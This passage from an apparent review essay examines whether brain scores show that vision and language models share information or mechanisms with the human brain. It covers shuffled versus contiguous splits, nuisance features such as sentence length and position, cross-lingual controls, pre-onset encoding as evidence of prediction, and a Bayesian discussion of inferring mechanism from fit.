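Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two individuals, and $X_m$ is the network's activations for the same stimuli. The network passes this part if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the network is not systematically farther from the brains than they are from one another. Suppose that, after correction, a network predicts a person's responses with a score of 0.60 and other people's brains predict them with a score of 0.65. The network is then far from a perfect score but only 0.05 below the score for other brains.

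Feather and colleagues report that some models reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals for macaque IT, and nearly 90% for mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short of that standard for part of the monkey frontal cortex, and they have not yet reached it for human hearing and language.

The test may be too easy to pass, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal. With few individuals, the statistical test can hardly detect any difference. The macaque dataset in the first version of Brain-Score has two monkeys, which gives two values in each set. A two-sided rank-sum test on two sets of two can't produce a p-value below 0.33, so even a very poor network would pass the statistical part. Researchers would then have to rely on whether the network looks systematically farther away, which is hard to judge from four numbers.

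Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the data, not the test. Researchers can measure how the similarity between individuals changes as they add neurons, stimuli and repetitions, and use the result to decide what to record next. They also accept that a network that passes has only avoided rejection so far. Their answer is reasonable, but it means a pass is informative only if a bad model could have failed on that dataset.

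More data may not be enough if the measure doesn't separate the candidate models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) adopts the same standard and compares a wide range of vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching natural videos. Diverse models scored similarly, and many were effectively equivalent by the paper's criterion. If these models process the videos differently, they can't all do it as the brain does, and the scores don't identify which, if any, do.

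The requirement for matching behaviour rules out some networks that only appear similar to the brain. The network that relied on patches would fail it because it can't recognise objects in ordinary images. But a network that succeeds on the same images as people by using different features could still pass both parts, as long as its features and the ones people use occur together in every image that researchers try.

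## Do language models' brain scores survive controls?

A language model can get a good brain score just because its activations encode how long each sentence is and where it comes in a passage, even if the model has nothing else in common with the brain. Simple properties like these, which predict brain recordings without involving the mechanism in question, are called *nuisance features*. To see how much of a score depends on them, researchers can fit a regression using only these features, then check how much adding the model's activations improves its predictions. Many studies have long included some such controls, but the study that did most to popularise brain scores for language didn't control for sentence length or position.

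### The result of 2021

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The models ranged from static word embeddings to GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT2-XL scored best overall.

| Recordings | What people did | People | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's brain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (fMRI) | read 168 short passages, one sentence at a time | 10 | 0.32 | close to 1 |
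| Fedorenko (ECoG) | read 52 unconnected sentences, one word at a time | 5 | 0.17 | close to 1 |
| Blank (fMRI) | listened to 8 stories | 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The paper describes the best results as nearly 100% of the explainable variance, but only a small part of the variance was explainable. The ceiling for the Pereira recordings was a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance in a voxel. For the stories, GPT2-XL's correlation was only about 0.06.

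Schrimpf and colleagues drew conclusions that went well beyond the scores. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), whereas performance on other language tasks didn't predict brain scores. They took this as evidence that prediction "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Untrained networks with random parameters also scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer design was itself somewhat brain-like. Models that did well on one set of recordings tended to do well on the others, and the team thought this ruled out quirks of a particular dataset as the explanation for the scores.

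### How shuffled splits inflate a score

A brain score depends on which recordings researchers hold out to test the regression. In a *shuffled split*, they pick test sentences at random, so they may fit the regression on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and test it on the third. In a *contiguous split*, they hold out whole passages or stories. Schrimpf's team used shuffled splits.

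Brain recordings made close together tend to be similar, partly because the blood response is slow. With a shuffled split, a model can exploit this by giving neighbouring sentences similar activations. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that does nothing else. It never receives the text. It gives each sentence a vector that overlaps with those of its neighbours in the same passage and has nothing in common with those of other passages. For two passages of three sentences, the vectors might look like this:

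| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Passage A, first | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Passage A, second | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Passage A, third | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Passage B, first | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 |

Suppose a voxel was unusually active throughout passage A. If the first and third sentences are in the training data, the regression gives positive weights to the first three numbers, so it correctly predicts high activity for the second sentence. If all of passage A is held out, those three numbers are always zero in training, so the regression can't learn weights for them and fails to predict the high activity.

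With shuffled splits, this model predicted the Pereira recordings better than GPT2-XL did. To measure how far the two models explain the same variation, Feghhi and colleagues calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of variation that a regression explains in held-out recordings. If the simple model explains 3%, GPT2-XL explains 4% and the two together explain 4.5%, GPT2-XL adds 1.5 points to the simple model. That is 37.5% of its own 4%, so the simple model accounts for the other 62.5%. The actual figures were 81.5% in one of the two Pereira experiments and 62.7% in the other. In the ECoG recordings the figure was 57%.

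Sentences in the same passage are usually about the same topic, so some of the shared variation was probably a response to language, even though the text-free model could predict it. But a shuffled split can't separate that response from slow changes in the signal, and a model that receives no text can do well on it.

Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored highest on the Pereira recordings. The early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous ones, so choosing a layer by its shuffled score would have meant choosing the wrong one.

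Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the comparison with more than 40 models, contiguous splits and a penalised regression. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero, and contextual models still did better than static embeddings. The other main patterns from 2021 did not hold up:

- Among contextual models, brain scores no longer rose significantly with next-word prediction on any of the three datasets. A correlation appeared only when the comparison included static embeddings, which are poor at both.
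- Models that did well on one dataset no longer tended to do well on another. Without the two static models, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant.
- Models that read left to right no longer consistently outscored those that use words on both sides.

The last pattern also depended on how researchers turned a language model's token vectors into one vector per sentence, a choice that few studies examine. They had to do this because the Pereira recordings have only one value per voxel for each sentence. Schrimpf's team used only the vector for the last token, the full stop. With that method, left-to-right models were significantly better in 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons on those recordings, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the vectors instead, the figure was below 10%.

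### Length, position and the words themselves

Contiguous splits prevent a model from scoring higher merely because neighbouring recordings are similar, but they don't remove nuisance features that recur in every passage, such as sentence length. These features explained why untrained networks scored so well.

A network with random parameters can encode sentence length because its feed-forward parts turn inputs centred on zero into outputs that are positive on average. Each token therefore adds a small positive amount, and the sum over a sentence grows with the number of tokens. The network also encodes position, because GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random but fixed, so sentences at the same place in different passages have similar sums. Feghhi's team found that length and position accounted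 for 98.4% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in one Pereira experiment and 100% in the other. The network did not significantly improve on these two features in any voxel. The untrained networks' scores are therefore no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

For the trained GPT2-XL, the team added features in steps, from simple to complex. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's brain score each set of features could explain, using contiguous splits.

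| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| … and static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| … and word senses (the mouse on a desk or in a field) | 86% | 93% |
| … and grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

The 81% and 90% shouldn't all be counted as spurious. Length and position are nuisance features for most questions about language, but static embeddings represent what words mean, and a brain that understands a sentence has to represent that too. The lower rows concern context, which distinguishes a modern language model from a list of word vectors. Context made only a small difference here, and GPT2-XL as a whole explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in these recordings.

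In all three datasets in the 2026 paper, position and word rate (the number of words in each stretch of text), together with static embeddings for the Pereira recordings, accounted for more than 80% of the variation in brain responses that GPT2-XL explained. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3% of voxels and 5% of electrodes, and in none of the brain regions in the story data. Results were similar for three other language models.

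These percentages might understate what language models contribute, for two reasons. First, a regression with 1,600 inputs and a few hundred noisy recordings can overfit even with a penalty, so the comparison may favour the simple features. Second, controlling for position may also remove responses to meaning. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who discovered this attributed it to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict that rise very well without explaining it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such responses reflect position, meaning or both.

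### How far the criticism reaches

The first version of the 2026 paper was a preprint called *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study, but worried that readers would take the criticism as an indictment of the whole field. Nastase checked papers from several research groups, including the podcast experiment by Goldstein's team, which included Nastase, and found that most had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Nastase admitted that the selection of papers was biased.

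Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found that only one had shuffled its data. The published paper has a milder title than the preprint and limits its conclusions to the three datasets.

Nastase also argued that those datasets are small and unusual. People read isolated sentences or short passages with gaps between them, and the rhythm of the presentation may have masked the response to the language. The 2021 study also examined only areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. An area can pass that test by being equally active for every sentence, but an encoding model needs activity that varies between sentences. Nastase pointed to larger studies that do find a link between next-word prediction and brain scores, including Caucheteux and King (2022), which used fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95. Hadidi and colleagues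 accept that research on other datasets tends to support such a link, though they note that in Caucheteux and King's study the two could diverge as training went on.

So the 2021 recordings don't support the link, but they aren't evidence against it elsewhere. A study can also use contiguous splits and still not control for nuisance features. Nastase says that many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016. Controls for position are much rarer. Antonello's team noticed that fMRI signals ramp up during about the first 100 seconds of a story, and excluded that part from its tests. Hadidi's team found a similar effect in the Blank stories and suspects that it may be present in other story datasets. If so, some of the larger studies would need to be checked for it, even though their splits were sound.

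### A test that no model passed

Jia devised a much stricter test, called L-PACT, and applied it to six language models and three sets of recordings. It has four gates:

1. The model's activations must predict held-out recordings better than nuisance features do, and better than the best of several substitutes. These include random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time, so that they line up with the wrong words.
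2. The pattern of the model's scores across brain areas must resemble the pattern found between brains, again more closely than the substitutes do.
3. Removing a candidate mechanism from the activations, such as surprisal or syntax, must damage the matching predictions more than others.
4. The model's advantage must be large enough relative to how well brain recordings agree with one another.

None of the 146 comparisons passed any of the gates. At the first gate, the shifted activations and the random numbers were among the most frequent winners. That is a bad sign for a brain score, because if activations for the wrong words predict the brain as well as those for the right words, the prediction doesn't depend on which words the model was given.

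A test that nothing passes may be impossible to pass, so Jia included positive controls. Simulated data with a known signal passed all four gates. Jia also replaced the model with one set of brain recordings and compared it with another set. In Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, these comparisons passed on all nine summaries of the second gate. In the podcast recordings used in Goldstein's experiment, they passed on none of the nine, so we could hardly expect a language model to pass that gate on the same recordings. Jia did not put real brain recordings through the first or third gate, so only simulated data has passed the whole test.

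The first gate's rule also makes it difficult for small effects to pass. Noise usually inflates the highest of several scores, so a model with a small but real advantage can lose to a substitute that scored well by chance. Because no comparison passed the first gate, all 4,320 tests of removed mechanisms failed automatically, so the failures at the four gates are not independent.

The result is also harder to interpret because only 35 of the 414 comparisons at the first gate had a positive correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings. In the rest, there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain away. Other teams have found clear predictions in some of the same recordings, which suggests that Jia's analysis was not very sensitive. The data are also narrow, since one MEG dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters.

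Jia doesn't conclude that brains and language models are unrelated, and concedes that strict controls can remove some genuine responses to language. The result shows that these models and recordings don't justify claiming a shared mechanism. It is much weaker evidence against shared information, which the test may have missed.

### Changing the language

Another kind of control keeps the nuisance features fixed and changes what the model has learned. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two models of the same size and design, using fMRI recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, French or Mandarin. LLaMA-2-7B was trained mostly on English text, while Chinese made up the largest part of Baichuan2-7B's training data. The table gives the models' brain scores as a fraction of the noise ceiling.

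| Model | English listeners | French listeners | Mandarin listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Word rate and position can't explain this reversal, because they were the same for both models. Differences between the scanners or the groups of listeners can't explain it either. Some of the score must come from what the models learned about a particular language. Nuisance features could still account for much of the roughly 0.5 that each model scored in its weakest language. Part of the reversal might also come from how the models divide text into tokens, since a model trained on little Chinese may split Chinese words into less useful pieces.

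In *Multilingual computational models reveal shared brain responses to 21 languages*, De Varda and colleagues used models trained on many languages to test whether a match between model and brain carries over between languages. According to Guo and colleagues, a regression fitted to brain recordings in some languages could predict responses to a language it had not been fitted to. The particular words of a language can't explain that, so the study is evidence that models and brains share something about meaning. But every language has longer and shorter sentences, so the transfer doesn't by itself rule out sentence length or word position as explanations. The study also had little data for each language. One part had two or three participants per language, and the stimuli lasted about four and a half minutes.

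*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* analyses the same *Little Prince* recordings as Guo's team and holds out whole segments of about ten minutes for testing. The model BERT predicted activity in largely the same areas in all three languages, but static embeddings predicted it at least as well. If a transformer's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best predict sensory areas and later layers should best predict areas that integrate meaning. This pattern did not appear consistently across the languages.

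The study concludes that the scores probably reflect word meanings that persist across layers, not a shared sequence of computations. But context helped in 46 of 416 brain areas, where BERT's last layer explained variation that its input embeddings did not. The input embeddings explained nothing beyond the last layer in any area. Context may also have had little chance to help, because the story has simple grammar and the model received only one sentence at a time.

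Some of these scores may not reflect even word meaning. The highest were in the primary auditory cortex, although the models had received only text. Toneva's team had traced a similar result to word length. Mesgarani (2026) compared models trained on speech instead of text with ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast. Simple features of speech, such as its sounds and grammar, accounted for most of the match. Some of the match related to meaning remained after controlling for lower-level features.

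### How much of the network is involved

A brain score doesn't reveal whether a prediction depends on most of a network's activity or only a little of it. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured this by forcing the regression through a bottleneck:

$$Y \approx X A B$$

Here $X$ holds the network's activations for every word, and $Y$ holds the recordings from every electrode or voxel. The matrix $A$ reduces each word's activations to $k$ numbers, and $B$ predicts the recordings from those numbers. Paris and Finn raised $k$ until the predictions stopped improving.

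Predicting brain activity took only 1–3% of the network's dimensions, which would be between 16 and 48 for a 1,600-unit layer of GPT2-XL. The average was 20 in the podcast recordings. Keeping the directions in which the activations vary most instead usually took hundreds of dimensions. So the directions that predict the brain are not those that account for most of the variation in the network's activity.

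These few directions also worked for people whose recordings weren't used to find them. Paris and Finn left out one participant at a time, found the directions from everyone else's recordings, and refitted only the last step for the person left out. The predictions were nearly as good as they could be, still with only tens of dimensions. Directions found in one dataset also worked in others, including from ECoG to fMRI, but less well. Overfitting would not easily produce this kind of stability.

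A small number of shared dimensions is no sign that a network understands language, because the bottleneck result was consistent across the models, including a GPT-2 with random parameters. Length and word rate would fit easily into twenty dimensions. The number probably also underestimates what brains and networks share, because weak common features disappear in noisy recordings. Parra found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after reducing the number of dimensions, so they are not just a result of having so many units to choose from.

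*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) suggests what the useful directions might be. The study broke a model's activations into features ranging from very general to very specific, and found that the general ones were the most useful for predicting brain responses. It interprets this to mean that the model and the brain organise language partly by the same features, but presumably arrive at them in very different ways.

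### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same words and the same length, but they describe different events. Pairs like this are a good test of whether a model matches the brain on more than word meaning, because static embeddings and word counts are the same for both sentences.

*When word order matters*, a study in *eLife*, tested this directly with 108 sentences designed to separate the meanings of the words from the structure of the sentence. Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. Transformers matched the readers' brain activity better than models that ignore word order, so they do represent something relevant about structure. But they matched it poorly overall, and significantly less well than models explicitly designed to encode how the words relate to one another.

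This result bears most directly on mechanism, because working out who did what to whom is central to understanding a sentence. In ordinary stories, word meaning and structure go together, so a model can score well without getting the structure right. The *eLife* sentences separate the two, much as the fork and the tennis ball separated gloss from roundness. However, people rarely read such carefully matched sentences, and the reviewers noted that the stimuli were highly controlled. A transformer may also represent the difference between the two dogs' stories perfectly well, but in a form that doesn't resemble the brain's.

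### Which claim survives

Brain scores give the most support to the second of the three readings of "brains and models are alike", that they carry some of the same information. After controls, the shared information is mostly distinctions among word meanings, with a smaller contribution from context. The best evidence for this overlap is the reversal between English and Chinese models, because sentence length, position and word rate were the same for both. The few directions that carry over to new people are weaker evidence, because everyone who hears a story hears the same sentence lengths and word rates.

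Goldstein's experiment fits this reading. It used contiguous splits, and at some electrodes GPT-2's contextual embeddings explained variation that static embeddings did not. But static embeddings still predicted activity at many electrodes, so most of what the brain and the model shared there may also have been information about individual words.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker. Results from untrained networks no longer support it, the layers don't line up consistently with stages in the brain, and transformers do poorly on sentences that separate structure from words. A researcher could reasonably use a language model to predict which topics or kinds of word will activate a brain area, after checking the prediction against length, position and word rate. But brain scores have not provided the evidence needed to use the same model to infer how the brain works out who chased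 whom in a sentence.

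## Does a good fit show a shared mechanism?

The strongest claim researchers have made from brain scores is that brains predict upcoming words as language models do. A match with brain activity after a word can't show this, because the listener has already heard the word. Goldstein and colleagues therefore looked for a match before the word began. If the brain activates its representation of a word in advance, the word's embedding should predict brain activity from before the word begins, which researchers call *pre-onset encoding*.

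### Activity before the word

In the podcast experiment, Goldstein's team fitted a separate regression at each moment before and after the start of a word. They found an early match, which was stronger for words that were easy to predict. Those two results became the hallmarks of prediction in the brain.

Older evidence that people predict upcoming words was less direct. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond differently to unexpected ones, but these effects come after the word has started. They might reflect fitting the word into the sentence rather than predicting it. A signal that comes before the word seemed to avoid that problem.

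The team also tested whether the early signal appeared only because GPT-2's embedding of a word contains information about the words before it, and so could predict the brain's response to those words. The signal remained when the team used static embeddings, and even when it gave each word a random vector and deleted word pairs that occurred more than once. It also remained after the team removed from each embedding what it shared with its neighbours.

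### Systems that cannot predict

These controls may not be enough, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Sherlock" usually comes just before "Holmes". Suppose a brain area responds strongly to the sound of "Sherlock" and never anticipates anything. Its activity will still be high just before "Holmes" begins, so a regression can learn to predict that activity from the vector for "Holmes". Grammar has similar effects, since "goes" often follows "he" or "she". The effect should be stronger for predictable words, because a word is predictable only if it is closely tied to what came before.

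Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first found both hallmarks in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Over part of the period before the word, the regression did 17% to 46% better for words that GPT-2 XL had ranked first than for other words, though the correlations differed by at most about 0.01.

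Then they replaced the brain signal with two things that contain the story but can't anticipate it. One was the sequence of word vectors, so each word's vector had to predict the vectors of earlier words. The other was the audio of the narrator's voice, measured as overall loudness and energy in eight frequency bands. Both hallmarks appeared in the word vectors and in the audio, and they appeared again when the team used the podcast from Goldstein's original experiment.

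The earlier controls also failed on the sound. Deleting repeated word pairs did not remove the effect. The team also subtracted the part of each word's vector that the previous word's vector could predict. This removed the dependency between the vectors, but the altered vectors still predicted the preceding sounds. The altered vector for "Holmes" still differs from every other word's, so the regression can again learn to predict the preceding sound of "Sherlock" from it.

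Another set of MEG recordings suggests that the brain signal follows the stimulus. In that experiment, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech, and the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings. Schönmann and colleagues think the artificial speech is the more likely reason, but this experiment collected less than a tenth as much data per person, which might also explain the missing brain effect.

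So pre-onset encoding can't distinguish a brain that predicts the next word from one that only processes the current one. In *Language Models* (2026), a commentary on the study, Antonello calls the second possibility the "mirage" pathway. But the result is not evidence that brains don't predict, and Schönmann's team accepts the older evidence that they do. A reviewer also pointed out that the first version of *Stimulus dependencies* did not settle whether these dependencies explain all of the early signal.

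Schönmann and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the embedding of an upcoming word must predict the brain signal better than it predicts the stimulus. Their MEG data did not pass. However, MEG recordings are noisier than the stimulus, so a brain that does predict upcoming words could easily fail the test. ECoG recordings might be clean enough to make it fair.

### Comparing the signal before and after a word

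If the brain activates a word's representation early, the early activity should resemble the activity the word later produces. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) looked for this resemblance in the same ten-hour MEG recordings and in the podcast recordings from Goldstein's experiment. They fitted a regression to the signal about 300 milliseconds after the start of each word, when the match is best, and applied it unchanged to earlier moments.

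The regression worked only in a narrow window just before the word, so it could explain at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. The team then removed from the early signal whatever correlated with the later one. This eliminated the small overlap but left most of the pre-onset encoding, so the early signal is mostly not an early copy of the response to the word.

In another test, the team predicted the brain's response to a word from the embeddings of that word and the next. Adding the next word improved the predictions only once people had heard it, whereas adding previous words helped even after the current word had begun. An earlier fMRI study had found that adding future words improved predictions. Azizpour's team suggests that fMRI, which blurs several words together, may have picked up expectations about the general meaning rather than about particular words.

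*eLife* published *Reassessing prediction in the brain* as a preprint with reviews, and called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete. The editors wanted more detail about the analyses and more attention to other interpretations. One reviewer objected that the comparison excludes only one kind of prediction, because a brain might represent its predictions in a compressed or probabilistic form that looks nothing like its response to the actual word.

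Azizpour's team accepted this in a provisional reply, but argued that the test with future words also covers other kinds of prediction. If the brain represented the next word in any form that a linear regression could detect, adding that word's embedding should have improved the fit. This is a good answer, but it relies on a null result, and another reviewer noted that the paper gave few significance tests or noise estimates. The team also gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, fewer than in earlier studies.

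The team originally concluded that dependencies between neighbouring words couldn't explain the early signal, because the signal survived when they removed the influence of the previous eight words from each embedding. Schönmann's test on the narrator's voice shows why that kind of subtraction isn't enough. In their reply, Azizpour and colleagues concede that the remaining dependencies might explain what is left of the signal.

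Some members of Goldstein's team have since responded in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026). They call the nature of the early signal "a subject of active debate" and see the lack of overlap as consistent with their own view. They propose that the brain represents the current context, along with a range of features that the next word is likely to have. It would not activate one particular word in advance, since that word might be wrong.

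That is a plausible account of prediction, but it weakens the original argument. The early signal seemed to be direct evidence of prediction because it resembled the representation of the upcoming word. If prediction is equally compatible with a signal that doesn't resemble that representation, the comparison no longer tests for prediction. A brain that only tracked the current context would also produce a similar signal, because the context gives information about the next word.

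### Useful features without prediction

Language models might fit the brain because they learn broadly useful features of language, rather than because the brain also predicts words. To predict words in every kind of text, a network needs features that reflect grammar, meaning, topic and much else. Those features are useful for almost any language task, so a brain that understands speech would probably need similar ones whether or not it predicts. Antonello and Huth make this argument in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024), where they describe next-word prediction as an effective way to discover such features.

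*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that a network's intermediate layers match the brain best. If the match came from prediction itself, we might expect it to be best near the output, where the network predicts the next word. The paper also measures each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers one needs to describe its activations. The dimension is highest in those same intermediate layers, where the model builds up complex features of the text. In later layers, the dimension falls as the network narrows in on a prediction, and the match with the brain gets worse.

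Someone who thinks brains predict could reply that the middle layers learned their features only because training rewarded prediction, and that the later layers use those features to predict. A brain might also build rich features first and then predict from them, so the pattern across layers is compatible with prediction in the brain. But the pattern counts against using the match as evidence for prediction, because the match is best where the network is still representing its input.

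A brain score helps little in choosing between these accounts because, as Paris and Finn note, it doesn't show which components of a layer produced the match. Training networks on another demanding language task would be more useful. If their features fitted the brain equally well, next-word prediction would be only one of several ways to obtain such features.

### The form of the inference

The argument from fit to mechanism has a simple structure:

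1. If the brain predicts words as GPT-2 does, GPT-2's embeddings will predict brain activity.
2. GPT-2's embeddings predict brain activity.
3. Therefore, the brain predicts words as GPT-2 does.

Guest and Martin object that this kind of reasoning affirms the consequent, like the argument that floating rats must be depressed because antidepressants make them float less. The embeddings could also predict brain activity for another reason, such as having generally useful features.

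*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives examples of accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements well, although it had them moving on circles within circles around the Earth. More recently, researchers trained a network on orbits simulated from Newton's laws. It predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that it had not learned the laws.

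Their example of *Centaur* is closer to brain scores. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models did, and the extra training also made its activations match fMRI recordings better. But critics found that Centaur could sometimes predict choices accurately from patterns in the sequence of previous choices, without any information about the task. Serre and Pavlick consider this strategy incompatible with how people make decisions. So a model can fit both behaviour and brain activity at least partly for reasons that don't apply to people.

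### How much do many matches add?

Defenders of the inference can reply that scientists rarely have deductive proof of a theory. A successful prediction makes a theory more probable, and language models have matched brain recordings in many experiments. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

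Here $M$ is the hypothesis of a shared mechanism and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction compares how probable the evidence is with and without a shared mechanism.

Suppose a shared mechanism has a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and pre-onset encoding has a 95% chance of appearing if the brain shares GPT-2's mechanism and a 10% chance otherwise. Finding pre-onset encoding then multiplies the odds by 9.5, which raises the probability to 70%. Schönmann's results suggest that the 10% is far too low, since pre-onset encoding also appears in a soundtrack. If we change it to 90%, the same finding raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. These numbers are invented, but a control experiment can in this way greatly reduce a finding's value as evidence without casting doubt on the finding itself.

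Repeating the experiment may not help much either. Suppose brains and models either share a mechanism, share useful features but not a mechanism, or share neither, with starting probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. A good match has a 90% chance of appearing in each of the first two cases and a 30% chance in the third.

| Good matches so far | Shared mechanism | Shared features only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
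| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | under 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | under 1% |

The reply is partly right, because the matches do make a shared mechanism more probable. But they do so only by ruling out the possibility that brains and models have nothing in common. A shared mechanism starts out half as probable as shared features alone and is still half as probable after ten matches, so no number of further matches would raise its probability above one third.

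A single result that the two hypotheses predict differently would be stronger evidence. If it had an 80% chance of appearing with a shared mechanism and a 20% chance with shared features alone, finding it would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 33% to 67%. Failing to find it would lower the probability to 11%.

Small advantages could also add up. If each match had a 90% chance of appearing with a shared mechanism and an 80% chance with shared features alone, ten matches would raise the probability of a shared mechanism to 62%. This calculation assumes the matches are independent, but studies often use the same recordings and the same few language models, so a quirk of one dataset can produce several matches. Goldstein's, Azizpour's and Jia's teams, as well as Paris and Finn's, have all used the podcast recordings.

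### Does the best-fitting model have to be the right one?

To test whether choosing the best-fitting of many models avoids this problem, researchers need data for which they already know the right answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, created such data with twenty vision models. They started with 4.5 million judgements in which people had chosen the odd one out among pictures of objects. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to these judgements, and adjusted the models so that their responses varied as much as people's.

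Next, they used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, fitted all twenty models to them, and checked which one predicted them best. If fit were a reliable guide, the best predictor would always be the model that had generated the data. This happened more often with more data, but less than 80% of the time even with millions of simulated judgements.

Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the linear transformation, which changes the relations among a model's representations of the objects. A flexible enough transformation can make the wrong model look right. The number of dimensions that remained after the transformation also affected the errors. They conclude that a more flexible transformation improves a model's predictions but makes it harder to identify the right model.

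The study concerns vision and behaviour, so its 80% doesn't apply directly to brain scores for language. Brain recordings have many more channels than a choice among three pictures, which could make the right model easier to identify. But they are noisy, and language studies often have only a few hundred sentences. In one respect, Avitan and Golan's test was easier than any comparison with a real brain, because the right model was always among the candidates. Nobody thinks any existing language model is an exact model of the brain, so the winner of a real comparison will be wrong in some way that the score doesn't show.

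Independent knowledge of how the brain processes language would help researchers judge whether the best-fitting model shares the brain's mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that neuroscientists don't yet understand the stages of language processing well enough to say what a successful mapping between a model and the brain would be. As an example of how unclear even the basic anatomy is, it cites a survey of how language neuroscientists define Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions.

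### A shared format instead of a shared mechanism

Nastase and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a linear fit does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They also list large differences, such as the thousands of years it would take a person to read the text used to train newer GPT models. They argue that brains and language models represent language in a similar format, which they call a *population code*. In this format, a pattern of activity across many units represents each word in its context, and a single unit helps represent many different things.

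Nastase and colleagues think that neither brains nor language models process sentences by applying rules to symbols or keep grammar separate from meaning. They are arguing against a tradition in linguistics that began with Noam Chomsky. Some of their best evidence comes from about 100 hours of ECoG recordings of natural conversation. Embeddings from Whisper, a network that turns speech into text, predicted brain activity much better than symbolic features such as phonemes and parts of speech. Many electrodes also responded to both speech sounds and meaning.

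This supports a shared format but is weaker evidence against rules. An embedding contains much of the information in a list of phonemes or parts of speech, along with a lot more, so it could predict brain activity better than the list even if the brain also used those categories. And in the *eLife* study of matched sentences, models that explicitly encoded the relations between words did better than transformers.

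Nastase and colleagues warn that researchers can recover grammatical categories from a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use them in its computations. The same caution applies to features recovered from brain activity.

A shared format also justifies few transfers. Nastase and colleagues say that population codes appear almost everywhere in neuroscience, including in the systems for vision and movement. If so, two systems can share this format and use it for quite different things.

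Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, rejects the inference from similar abilities to similar mechanisms altogether. Resnik imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution, read nearly everything ever written, and become excellent conversationalists. We would have no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also doubts that the contravariance principle applies to language, because language involves several very different problems, and a system could solve each of them in its own way.

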